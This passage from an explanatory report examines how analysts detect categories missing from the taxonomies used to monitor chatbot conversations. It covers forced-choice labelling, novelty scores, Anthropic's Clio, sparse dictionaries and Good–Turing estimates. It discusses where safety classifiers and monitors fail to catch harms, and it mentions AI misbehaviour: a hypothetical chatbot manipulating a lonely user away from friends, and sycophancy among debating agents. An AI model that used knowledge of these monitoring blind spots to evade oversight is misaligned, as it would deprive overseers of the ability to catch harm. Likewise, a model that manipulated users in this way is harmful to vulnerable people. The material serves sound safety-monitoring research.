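A coarse list can stay the same, which makes results easier to compare. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used OpenAI's categories so that they could compare their results with published figures. They could not compare their own clusters even across the four countries until they merged the clusters into themes, a step they call lossy. If a company redrew its categories every month, its managers could not tell whether a rise in recorded fraud came from more fraud or a broader definition.

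An "other" option that is easy to choose can also make labels worse. People who don't know the answer to a test question sometimes pick "none" after ruling out a few options, and a hurried labeller can do the same. Training a model to use the option can lead to similar errors. When Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with a "none" option, its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% where "none" was right but fell from 64% to 55% where "none" was one of the wrong answers.

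Because most items fit a category, even slight overuse of "other" can fill it with mistakes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations fit no category, and the classifier sends 80% of these to "other", along with 5% of the 9,500 that do fit. "Other" then contains 400 real misfits and 475 mistakes. Under forced choice, the classifier would probably have labeled most of those 475 correctly.

An analyst can keep most of the benefits of both approaches by asking the labeller which named category is closest and whether it fits. The answers to the first question continue the old series, and the answers to the second indicate gaps. The second question needs careful wording, because "does this fit?" and "does this partly fit?" mean different things and could get different answers. For one passage that contained half of the information needed to answer a question, Munot's models gave a probability of at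 most 0.14 that it "supports" the answer, but at least 0.52 that it has information answering part of the question.

### Looking inside the categories

An analyst with years of forced-choice labels can still search them for gaps, for example by measuring how spread out a category is. The analyst embeds the category's conversations from an earlier period and averages the embeddings to find the category's centre. A conversation's distance from this centre is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its embedding and the centre.

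In the worked example, suppose the 2,000 ordinary conversations under suicide and self-harm have an average distance of 0.20 from the centre, and the 200 new ones have an average of 0.40. Adding the new ones raises the category's average only to 0.218. Counting distant conversations works better. If 2% of the ordinary conversations and 75% of the new ones are more than 0.35 from the centre, the number beyond that distance rises from 40 to 190.

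A category's spread should be compared with its own past spread, because a wide spread is normal in a broad category. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (Zhang, Kim and Deng, 2025) sorted 182,330 chatbot conversations into 28 topics containing 455 subtopics, or about 16 per topic. This comparison over time can miss a new scam worded much like older ones, and a sudden increase in Urdu conversations might widen a category without adding a new concept.

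There is only poor evidence that falling confidence reveals a missing category, though it is a more obvious signal. Munot's models still gave their chosen option an average probability of 0.49 to 0.87 when the list had no correct option and no "none". The models in *When No Answer Is Correct* were nearly as confident after the correct answer was removed as before. Low confidence can also mean that two categories fit well, in which case the taxonomy needs clearer boundaries or multiple labels. Low confidence is probably best used to choose which conversations to read first.

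Disagreement between annotators may be more informative, if the analyst knows how much is normal. When Zhang, Kim and Deng had people label 100 conversations by topic, the annotators' agreement was only 0.58 (Cohen's kappa). Adding a few hundred misfits would barely change an overall figure like that, so it is more useful to look at which categories people confuse.

Suppose two annotators label the 500 new conversations independently, and each is as likely as the monitor to choose self-harm (40%), specialized advice (40%) or sexual content (20%). One would choose self-harm and the other specialized advice on 160 conversations, or 32% (2 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they normally split that way on 50 conversations a week, the new ones would more than quadruple the count, from 50 to 210.

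Using two language models as annotators is cheaper but riskier. If both tend to pick the first plausible category on the list, they will agree on the wrong label, much as Russell worried people did when labelling faces. Giving each model the categories in a different order reduces this problem. Conversations whose labels change with the order are also worth reading, because no category clearly fits them.

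The most direct check is to re-label a random sample from each category with "none of these fits" as an extra option, keeping everything else the same so that any change comes from that option. Asking for a short description makes the answers more useful. *Exploring Cultural Differences in the Recognition of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, a study of 80 Korean students, did this with faces by offering "no emotion" and "other (please specify)" alongside nine emotions.

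The analyst also needs to know how often the labeller uses the new option correctly. One way to find out is to delete a category from the list, say hate, and re-label conversations that clearly belong to it. The share that goes to "none" estimates the catch rate. Conversations that clearly fit a remaining category give the false rate, the share that goes to "none" by mistake. Then:

out-of-taxonomy rate ≈ (share labelled "none" − false rate) ÷ (catch rate − false rate)

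If the labeller chooses "none" for 4.9% of a representative sample, with a catch rate of 60% and a false rate of 2%, the estimated share that fits no category is (0.049 − 0.02) ÷ (0.60 − 0.02), or 5%. The catch rate is the least reliable part of this estimate because hate speech, for example, may be easier to recognise as a misfit than emotional dependence. The analyst should therefore repeat the test with several deleted categories, especially ones that have close neighbours.

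Re-labelling won't reveal the new scam, because "nonviolent crimes" already fits it. The analyst has to divide the category more finely. Zhang, Kim and Deng found that even some of their 455 subtopics, such as programming and fan fiction, were too large, so they also grouped conversations by keyword, which produced 14,482 keyword categories. A list that long would probably include a category that fits the scam, but nobody could track every category from week to week.

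## How can concepts that nobody listed be found?

Analysts can look for unlisted concepts by scoring single items for how unusual they are, grouping all the data without using the taxonomy, or running text through a sparse dictionary and checking for features that stand out. Each method works best on concepts that are fairly common and clearly visible in the text.

### Scoring single items

The simplest novelty score is an item's distance from the nearest known category, based on the same cosine similarity as the coverage measure:

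novelty = 1 − highest similarity to any category

Fereidouni and colleagues used a similarity threshold to extend their taxonomy of privacy complaints. They assigned a passage to its closest existing category if the similarity was at least 0.5, and put the rest in a separate pool from which new categories could be formed.

Low classifier confidence can also serve as a novelty score. Many classifiers give each category a raw score, then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual conversion depends only on the differences between raw scores. With two categories, an item with raw scores of 9 and 5 gets a probability of 98% for the first category, and so does an item with raw scores of 1 and −3. The first item may fit its category very well while the second fits neither, but the classifier is equally confident about both.

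Open-set recognition is the general task of sorting items into known classes and rejecting any that belong to none of them. Researchers usually test it by holding out classes, for example by training a classifier on eight of ten kinds of photograph and testing it on all ten. Out-of-scope intent detection is the same task for a chatbot that handles a fixed list of requests. A bank's chatbot may handle "check my balance" and "cancel my card", and should flag a question about paying rent in euros as out of scope. Developers can train it on examples of out-of-scope requests, but this helps most when new out-of-scope requests resemble those examples.

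New kinds are much harder to detect when they resemble known ones. The image detectors that Karmacharya and colleagues and Oh and colleagues built missed more than 80% of the photographs in a collection close to the known classes, but less than 20% in a distant one. Similarly, in text, a conversation in which the chatbot talks a lonely user out of seeing friends shares most of its vocabulary with conversations about self-harm, so its novelty score is low. The chatbot's advice sets it apart, but that advice may take up only two sentences. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these conversations, but also more of the slightly unusual ones that really are about self-harm. A dictionary's reconstruction error can also be used as a novelty score, but typos raise it too.

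A novelty score also doesn't measure whether a misfit recurs, and a misfit has to recur to count as a gap. Suppose a detector flags 17% of 500 new conversations and 5% of 9,500 ordinary ones. The analyst would then have 85 real misfits mixed with 475 false alarms. Reading all 560 would be slow, but grouping them by similarity would bring the 85 together if they resemble one another and the false alarms don't.

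### From conversations to clusters

The best-known system for grouping conversations without a list of topics is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. It leaves out private details.
2. An embedding model encodes each answer, and an algorithm called k-means divides the answers into a chosen number of clusters, so that each answer is close to the centre of its cluster.
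3. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. More clustering and prompting arrange the clusters into a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad headings at the top and thousands of narrow clusters at the bottom.
5. Analysts browse the hierarchy or a map of the clusters, which they can colour by growth rate, language or the share of requests that Claude refused.

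Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Researchers tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it placed 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio recovers common topics. But conversations written to fit a list of topics probably form clearer groups than real ones do, and the test did not measure whether Clio would find one rare topic among many common ones.

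The patterns Clio can find also depend on the question asked in the first step. If the model records only the user's task, it might summarize a conversation in which the chatbot discourages friendships as "advice on loneliness". The embedding model then receives no mention of the discouragement, so no clustering algorithm could recover it. An analyst who asked how the chatbot treated the user's other relationships would probably find the pattern, but would need to suspect it first.

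The analyst still has to compare the clusters with the taxonomy to find gaps. One way is to count the existing labels in each cluster. In the forced-choice example, a cluster of all 500 conversations about emotional dependence would contain three different hazard labels. When a coherent cluster has mixed labels, this suggests that the taxonomy has no category for it. Label counts would not reveal the new scam, because all 150 conversations in its cluster would be labeled nonviolent crimes. The analyst would have to notice the cluster's title or its growth.

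### What Clio found that safety classifiers missed

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

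The disagreements were more useful than the correlation. The classifiers wrongly flagged clusters about job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the requests in a cluster about uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

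These percentages are not detection rates, because some conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable. The researchers also treated Claude's ratings as correct, so a harm that Claude failed to recognise would not appear as a disagreement. Anthropic's policy already banned sexually explicit content, so the missed translations are evidence of classifier error, and a longer list of categories would not have helped.

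A better example of something the classifiers could not have found is a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that reads one conversation at a time would miss the network, whatever its categories. Together, the conversations formed a suspiciously large cluster, and Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts.

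Anthropic also ran Clio before the 2024 US elections, partly to look for harms it had not anticipated. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its policy already prohibited. The Clio paper does not report how often Clio detects harms missing from Anthropic's list, so the evidence that it can find them consists of individual cases.

### Why clusters miss rare events

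Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Privacy protection is one reason for this limit. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's summaries, describes the system as removing small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations (an illustrative figure). If one conversation in 100,000 involves a new harm, a sample of a million contains about ten. With a threshold of 50, Clio would remove even a cluster containing exactly those ten.

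Anthropic does not apply the size limit when it uses Clio for safety, but the ten conversations could still be missed. If k-means divides the million conversations into 5,000 clusters, each will hold 200 on average. The ten would probably be put in the nearest larger cluster and make up about 5% of it. A model that wrote a title from a sample of that cluster would describe the other 95%. Using more clusters would help, but then somebody has to read more titles.

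### Building on the known categories

Clio doesn't use existing labels, even when analysts have thousands of labelled conversations. Category discovery with some known classes uses a labelled set and a larger unlabelled set that mixes old classes with new ones. The algorithm first learns from the labels which differences matter. It then clusters all the items while keeping labelled items of the same class together. Any cluster without labelled items is a candidate for a new class.

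The algorithm can learn from the labels to group, for example, fraud in Urdu with fraud in English, but it can also learn to ignore a difference that matters only for the new class. If no existing category depends on how the chatbot treats the user's friends, training on the labels does not favor keeping that information.

Fereidouni and colleagues applied a related idea to app reviews. They started with an expert taxonomy of 20 broad privacy categories. They clustered the passages within each category, and separately clustered the passages that fitted none. An LLM then named the new groups. Clustering within the existing categories produced finer distinctions, such as tracking of driving behaviour and of financial transactions. The method also added branches that the expert taxonomy lacked, including network security and parental control. The parental control branch probably emerged partly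 because the data included reviews of teacher-approved apps.

It was much harder to tell how many of the new categories were really new. Two people judged the same 100 categories, and one called 27 of them novel while the other called 11 novel. They agreed on 74, including only six that both called novel. Cohen's kappa was 0.19, barely better than chance. GPT-4o labelled 44% novel. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore use their novelty score only to compare methods. Removing a known category from the expert taxonomy and checking whether the method found it again would have avoided most of this disagreement, but they did not run that test.

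### Asking a language model to write the list

Other systems have an LLM propose the categories directly. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on software engineering data, such as bug reports and build logs. TnT-LLM summarises each item, then repeatedly proposes, revises and reviews a list of categories. CLIMB first embeds and clusters the items, then uses LLMs to name each cluster and combine the names into a hierarchy, much as Clio does.

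The researchers ran both systems with five LLMs and compared the results with eight taxonomies that human experts had built from the same data:

| | TnT-LLM | CLIMB |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the experts' categories | 0.87–0.90 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Agreement between LLM annotators using the new list | 0.57–0.65 | 0.49–0.59 |

The recall scores give partial credit for similar wording, so 0.87 does not mean that TnT-LLM found exactly 87% of the categories. They also don't penalize extra categories, and TnT-LLM tended to produce overly complicated lists, so an analyst looking for gaps would have to sort the useful additions from the redundant ones. The LLMs may also have seen some of the experts' published taxonomies during training, which would make the task easier than finding a concept that nobody had written about.

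CLIMB was 15 to 40 times faster and 8 to 49 times cheaper. Its lists were about as good as the experts' when the categories matched obvious cues in the text, but worse when distinguishing the categories required technical inference. For example, two build failures with different causes can produce similar error messages, and a method that groups texts by similarity is likely to put them together. TnT-LLM is more expensive because an LLM does more of the reading. It could still be much cheaper than people, since one of the human studies that Nakashima and colleagues cite took 328 hours to build two taxonomies from 687 items.

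### Are sparse dictionaries better at finding concepts than using them?

In 2025, sparse dictionaries did poorly in two large evaluations, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*. In one, Kantamneni and co-authors trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, and found that a dictionary's features worked no better than the model's ordinary activations. In the other, by Wu and co-authors, four simpler methods beat a dictionary at detecting concepts, and prompting and fine-tuning beat it at making a model write about a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then deprioritised research on sparse autoencoders.

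Peng and colleagues argue that these tests all start with a known concept. If an analyst already wants to detect basketball players, a dictionary is an unnecessary intermediate step, and its reconstruction can only lose information. But a classifier for basketball players is useless to an analyst who doesn't know what to look for. A dictionary gives that analyst thousands of candidate concepts to filter by some criterion, such as being more common in this month's conversations than in last month's.

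They also argue that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, people or an LLM can label the texts for that concept directly and check whether the pattern is real. This works well against false discoveries, but it doesn't help with concepts that have no feature in the dictionary, because no feature would suggest them for checking.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher doesn't know that it answers a question, even if the concept itself is familiar. By this definition, finding that surprise makes people click on headlines counts as discovering an unknown concept, though "surprise" would be on many lists of emotions. A search for gaps in a taxonomy needs a stricter definition. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem, and that dictionaries may yet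 become competitive with other methods for those concepts.

### Recovering hidden topics with HypotheSAEs

The same five researchers ran the main test behind the argument. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a system that looks for concepts in text that predict an outcome. The system trains a small dictionary on embeddings of the texts, selects the features that best predict the outcome, and has an LLM name them from examples. A company could use the label "other" as the outcome and look for concepts that make it more likely.

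The names matter because people check the named concept and not the feature itself. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a concept or feature and texts that don't. Movva and colleagues prove that:

S for the named concept ≥ S for the feature − δ

For rare features, δ is roughly 1 minus the lower of the name's precision and recall. Suppose 30% of the conversations where a feature fires are labelled "other", compared with 2% of the rest, so S is 0.28. If the name's precision and recall are both 0.9, the conversations it describes must differ from the rest by at least about 0.18. If both are 0.7, δ is 0.30, which is larger than S, so the formula doesn't guarantee any difference.

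To test recovery, the researchers took articles and bills that people had already sorted into detailed topics. They marked a text as positive if it belonged to any of the five or 15 most common topics, hid the topics themselves, and asked each system to work out what the positive texts had in common. The scores are average F1:

| System | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
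|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| BERTopic, which clusters embeddings | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| NLParam, which trains a network and has an LLM name its parts | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC, which prompts an LLM with examples | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

HypotheSAEs found two of the five Wikipedia topics exactly and came close on the other three. For example, it proposed highways in New York State when the topic was roads in the whole Northeast. Its advantage over plain clustering is modest, especially for the bills. On three real datasets, including headlines and restaurant reviews, 45 of its 60 proposed concepts predicted the outcome in fresh data, and the other 15 were in effect false alarms. For the other systems, 20 to 24 proposed concepts predicted the outcome.

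A new harm would be harder to find than these topics. Every system had positive labels to guide its search, and the five Wikipedia topics covered an average of about 3% of the articles each. However, the LLM methods used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and current models might do better.

Searching thousands of features creates two further problems. If an analyst tests 60,000 features at the usual 5% level, about 3,000 will seem to matter by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore pairs the search with statistical tests designed for many features at once. A feature may also stand out only because one group of users is overrepresented. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step of HypotheSAEs to account for characteristics the researcher specifies, such as the user's group.

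### Ten planted texts among 990

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a ready-made dictionary of features instead of training one for each dataset. They ran text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each feature's highest strength in each document. Llama was used only to process the text, which could come from people or any other model. The dictionary had 65,536 features, 61,521 of them named.

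They then hid ten unusual texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, some discussed the rules of baseball in slang, and some gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. To find such combinations, the researchers looked for features that occur together more often than chance would predict:

NPMI = log(p(both) ÷ (p(first) × p(second))) ÷ −log p(both)

The NPMI score is 0 if two features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose 5 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian, 20 have many emojis, and 4 have both. NPMI is then 0.67, even though only four documents have both features. To remove obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only pairs of features whose names had dissimilar meanings.

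This recovered the planted combinations. An LLM that read the same texts found them inconsistently, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the documents. The dictionary method can therefore find patterns that Clio would probably lose in a larger cluster. But the dictionary already had features for Croatian and emojis, so only the combination was new. A rare pair can also score highly by chance, since two features that each fire once, in the same document, have an NPMI of 1. The 61,521 features form about 1.9 billion pairs, and Jiang and colleagues say an analyst has to do some sorting by hand.

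The method also found an oddity in the real data used to train a model called Tulu 3. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred with a feature for "hope" in the answers. Many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase and sometimes added it to answers about programming. The LLM baseline did not find this pattern.

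Dictionaries can also pick up differences that ordinary embeddings ignore. When Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, the embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or travel time. Clustering with only the dictionary features related to reasoning grouped them by how they were written, such as step by step with "first" and "then". These groups were less distinct. An LLM that saw only the cluster descriptions put 55% to 75% of the solutions back in the right group, compared with 94% and 98% for two of the three embedding clusters and 42% for the third. The researchers also had to choose reasoning as the theme, so their expectations still shaped the search.

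Gaps in the dictionary limit all of these methods. Jiang and colleagues suggest that about 4,000 features had no name because Goodfire, which made the dictionary, had removed many harmful ones. A company that used the named features to look for new harms might be missing the ones it needs. Feature absorption also affects the results, and retrieval worked best on text similar to the dictionary's training data.

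### Do internal and output methods find the same gaps?

Nobody seems to have shown that dictionaries find unlisted concepts inside a chatbot. HypotheSAEs and the method of Jiang and colleagues use dictionaries to analyse text, so their features describe how an embedding model or a reader model represents a conversation. That may differ from what happened inside the chatbot that produced it.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) comes closer to a comparison. It averages a model's activations over a passage, uses several methods that each name five main concepts in the average, and has an LLM judge compare these with the passage or with concepts that people identified in it. This tests whether activations and text yield the same main themes. Averaging favours concepts that are present throughout the passage. If a feature has a strength of 10 on one token in 500 and zero elsewhere, its average is only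 0.02, while its maximum, the measure Jiang and colleagues use, is 10. Agreement on main themes is therefore weak evidence that activations and text would reveal the same gaps in a taxonomy, because many gaps involve only a few tokens.

Each approach is also likely to find things the other misses. Peng and colleagues describe work in which Lindsey and co-authors watched a model write a rhyming couplet and found a "rabbit" feature active at the end of the first line, before the model wrote the second. Someone reading only the first line would have no sign of the plan, and if the model had then chosen a different word, the plan would never have appeared in the text. By contrast, the suspicious pattern in Clio's keyword network existed only across accounts, so the model's activations in any one of those conversations would probably have looked like those for an honest request.

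A fair test would withhold the same concept from both methods. Researchers could remove a known harm from a monitor's categories and train a dictionary on text without it, much as Zhang and colleagues did with the tench. They could then run both methods on conversations that include the harm at several frequencies, set the same limit on false alarms for each, and count how many cases each method finds and how many both find.

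## How many categories has nobody seen yet?

The kinds of item that appear only once in a sample are the best evidence about the kinds missing from it. If 12 of the 1,000 conversations an analyst reads are each the only one of their kind, the next thousand will probably include more kinds the analyst hasn't seen. Statisticians can use these counts to estimate how often a new kind will appear and how many kinds are missing.

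The analyst first has to sort the items without using the taxonomy, for example by describing each one in a few words and grouping the descriptions that match. A fixed list would only help estimate how many categories on the list have yet to occur. Suppose the analyst sorts 1,000 random conversations this way and finds 40 kinds, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice.

### The chance that the next item is new

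The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next item is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of items. In the example, the chance is 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%.

This works because each conversation can be removed in turn and checked against the other 999. Twelve of them would have been new to somebody who had read only the rest, because each is the only one of its kind.

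The same argument works in symbols. Suppose a kind makes up a share p of all items. It is still unseen after n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the next item belongs to it with probability p. Adding up over all kinds gives the expected chance that the next item is new:

M = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

In a sample of n + 1 items, the same kind appears exactly once with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ, because its one appearance could be in any of n + 1 places. Summing this over all kinds gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n + 1 gives M. The analyst has only n items, so f₁ ÷ n is slightly too high on average, but the difference is negligible in a sample of 1,000.

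*Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) calls the unseen share the "missing mass" and the rest, 98.8% here, the "sample coverage", which is different from a taxonomy's coverage.

*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) traces the idea to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code. I. J. Good published it in 1953. Good later recalled that Turing had a simple justification, which Good had since forgotten.

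An estimate based on 12 kinds is imprecise. If f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, a common approximation for its standard error is:

√(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) ÷ n

This gives about 0.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 2.2%.

### How many kinds are missing?

A 1.2% chance of something new could come from 12 unseen kinds that each make up 0.1% of conversations, or from 1,200 that each make up 0.001%. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the total number of kinds:

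total kinds ≥ kinds seen + f₁² ÷ 2f₂

In the example, this is 40 + 144 ÷ 12, or 52, so at least 12 kinds are probably missing.

The formula is easiest to understand if we suppose that every rare kind appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. The numbers of rare kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Since 12 kinds appear once and 6 appear twice, λ must be 1, and the number of unseen kinds is also 12. Each of these would make up about one conversation in 1,000, for a total of 1.2%, which matches the Good–Turing estimate.

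In practice, some kinds are much rarer than others, which can only increase the number missing for the same expected f₁ and f₂. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound, although chance can push an individual estimate above the true total. The bound can also be far below the true total. A thousand kinds that each occur once in ten million conversations would add only 0.1 to the expected number of kinds seen once, so the analyst would have almost no sign that they exist.

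Both estimates depend heavily on how the analyst groups the descriptions. If 4 of the 12 kinds seen once turn out to be common kinds described in different words, 36 kinds remain, 8 of them seen once, and Chao1 falls from 52 to about 41. Language models that write their own labels often produce several names for the same thing, so the analyst should check every kind seen once before using either formula.

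### What accumulation curves show

An accumulation curve plots the number of kinds found against the number of items read. It rises steeply at first, then flattens as new kinds turn up less often. Its slope at any point is the chance that the next item belongs to a new kind. Good–Turing therefore estimates the slope where the sample ends, and Chao1 gives a minimum for the height the curve would eventually reach.

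*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, an October 2026 study, includes a similar curve. The researchers built a taxonomy from 3,211 records, or traces, of failed debates between AI agents. They then drew random samples of different sizes from the same traces, ten times for each size below the full set, and counted how many of the taxonomy's 26 leaf labels appeared:

| Traces sampled | Leaf labels recovered |
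|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Samples of 50 traces recovered all 6 parent categories and all 11 child categories. The child categories are easy to find because they subdivide the three most common leaf labels, each applying to more than 40% of the traces. The rarest labels are much harder to find because only five traces involve an agent dogmatically refusing to revise its position, and only one involves sycophancy. At 2,000 traces, the missing 0.8% amounts to two misses across all ten samples, both almost certainly of sycophancy.

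This curve measures how quickly a sample recovers the existing list, not whether the list is complete. The researchers made the list from the same 3,211 traces, so the curve has to reach 100%, even if the taxonomy missed half of all failures.

Good–Turing doesn't help here either. Only one label appears in exactly one trace, so the formula predicts about one new label per 3,211 traces, or 0.03%. But the researchers used a language model to consolidate the proposed labels and instructed it not to keep tiny one-off labels. This is sensible if the aim is a usable taxonomy, but it removes the evidence that Good–Turing and Chao1 depend on. To use either estimator, an analyst needs the label counts from before consolidation.

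The study has better evidence on completeness. Three readers who had not seen the taxonomy described what went wrong in each of 200 random failed debates. The researchers could match 93.4% of the errors the readers described to a fine-grained label and 98.1% to a parent category. About one error in 15 therefore had no fine-grained label, even though the accumulation curve had flattened.

The 200 debates also came from the same eight datasets as the taxonomy, and different tasks produce different failures. Errors in calculation or in representing numbers appear in 25.9% of failed debates about finance questions, compared with 2.7% of other failed debates. Without the finance questions, this label would have been much rarer, and a label specific to a task the researchers left out would not appear at all. They acknowledge that new domains may reveal new kinds of failure, and that their data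 doesn't fully cover tasks that involve many tools or take a long time.

### Testing a claim of saturation

Researchers who build taxonomies by reading often stop when more data produces no new categories, a point they call saturation. Shelby and colleagues developed their taxonomy of user requests on 899 dialogues. They claimed saturation because the 1,247 user turns in their 294 test dialogues produced no new high-level mode or strategy.

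The test's 1,247 turns contained no new kinds, so an estimate based on the test alone would put the missing share at zero, even though a test that size could easily miss something that occurs once in 10,000 turns. It is more useful to estimate how common a missing mode could be without appearing in the test.

If a share p of turns belonged to a missing mode, the chance of finding none in n independent turns would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest share compatible with a clean result at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

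p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,247 independent turns, the limit is about 0.24%. On a service as busy as ChatGPT was in July 2025, that limit would be 43 million messages a week.

However, the turns are not independent, because a user who asks for help with code in one turn will probably ask for more in the next. It is safer to count whole dialogues. The limit is then 3 ÷ 294, so up to about 1% of dialogues could contain a missing mode. If the dialogues came from only 150 people who each asked for similar things every time, the limit would be about 2%.

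Clean results are much more informative about common problems than rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests in which a model produces no harmful output. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, close to the 294 dialogues in Shelby and colleagues' test. Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible rates. By that method, 294 clean dialogues multiply the odds that the missing share is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 4.4, but they leave the odds of 0.005% rather than 0.01% almost unchanged. Ruling out a missing mode that occurs in one dialogue in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean dialogues.

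Saturation also depends on how detailed a taxonomy is. Shelby and colleagues claim saturation for their 6 modes and 14 strategies, but not for the 57 request types below them. They also gave the 294 test dialogues free-form labels for use case, such as "Coding, java" and "Advice, parenting". Of the 99 labels, 57 appear once and 16 appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 19% of further dialogues would need a new label, and the Chao1 estimate is that there are at least 200 labels in total.

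Some of those labels overlap, such as "Writing, advertisement" and "Writing, advertising", so both figures are probably too high. The labels were also meant only to describe the sample. Even so, the same dialogues look saturated when sorted into six broad modes but far from saturated when sorted into use cases. The result for modes therefore offers little reassurance to a company that wants to notice a specific new use.

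After reading the first 899 dialogues, Shelby and colleagues also searched earlier research for kinds of request that were rare in their data, such as tip-of-the-tongue search, in which somebody tries to find a thing whose name they have forgotten. Searching earlier research can uncover rare categories and takes much less work than reading thousands more dialogues, but it finds only categories that somebody has already described.

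### How AI use breaks the assumptions

These formulas assume that the population is stable, the items are independent, and the labeller can recognise a new kind. Conversations with AI systems often violate all three.

The test dialogues came from public collections from 2023 and 2024. A use that began in 2025 did not exist when people wrote them, so no estimate based on the sample could account for it. A new feature or a change in who uses a product can create such a use within days. The estimates therefore cover only uses that already existed in the sampled population, and an analyst should repeat them on fresh data.

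Conversations aren't independent when people or programs repeat themselves. Suppose that, for 6 of the 12 kinds seen once in the worked example, the user had pasted the same odd request several times and the sample had included more than one copy. Those six kinds would no longer count as seen once, and the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 1.2% to 0.6%, although the unseen kinds hadn't changed. Automated accounts, such as the keyword network that Anthropic found with Clio, can repeat requests on a much larger scale. Sampling one conversation per account reduces the problem but doesn't solve it when one person controls many accounts.

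The labeller may also fail to notice a new kind. A single author of the taxonomy labelled all 1,247 turns in Shelby and colleagues' test. Someone who helped write the definitions is probably good at finding a way to make a turn fit. If a labeller recognises only a share d of new kinds, the rule of three becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (d × n)

With 294 dialogues and a labeller who recognises 60% of new kinds, the limit rises from 1% to 1.7%. Language models can recognise far fewer. The weakest model in Munot's legal cases recognised 7%, and at that rate about 15% of dialogues could contain a missing mode without the test revealing it. Kaur makes a related point that when harms are too rare for any practical test to find, better detection can help more than a larger set of passive prompts.

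Most of these failures make the unseen share look smaller than it is. The main exception is mistakenly splitting one kind into several, which makes the share look larger. So if an estimate stays high after duplicates are carefully merged, it is good evidence that the taxonomy is missing kinds. A low estimate is only weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete.

### Estimating what a language model has not said

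Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied the same statistics to the outputs of language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model can name. They asked each of nine models for 20 theorems, 30,000 times. They checked the answers against reference sites such as Wikipedia and counted two names as the same theorem if both led to the same page.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
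|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total because more of its answers were rare.

The method extends Good–Turing to predict how many new kinds would appear if the researchers collected t times as much data again:

new kinds ≈ f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

Suppose the rare kinds in the worked example also included two seen three times and none seen more often. Another 1,000 conversations (t = 1) would then add about 12 − 6 + 2 = 8 new kinds. As t increases, the later terms become very large. At t = 100, each kind seen three times adds a million to the estimate. Li and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version that gives the later terms much less weight.

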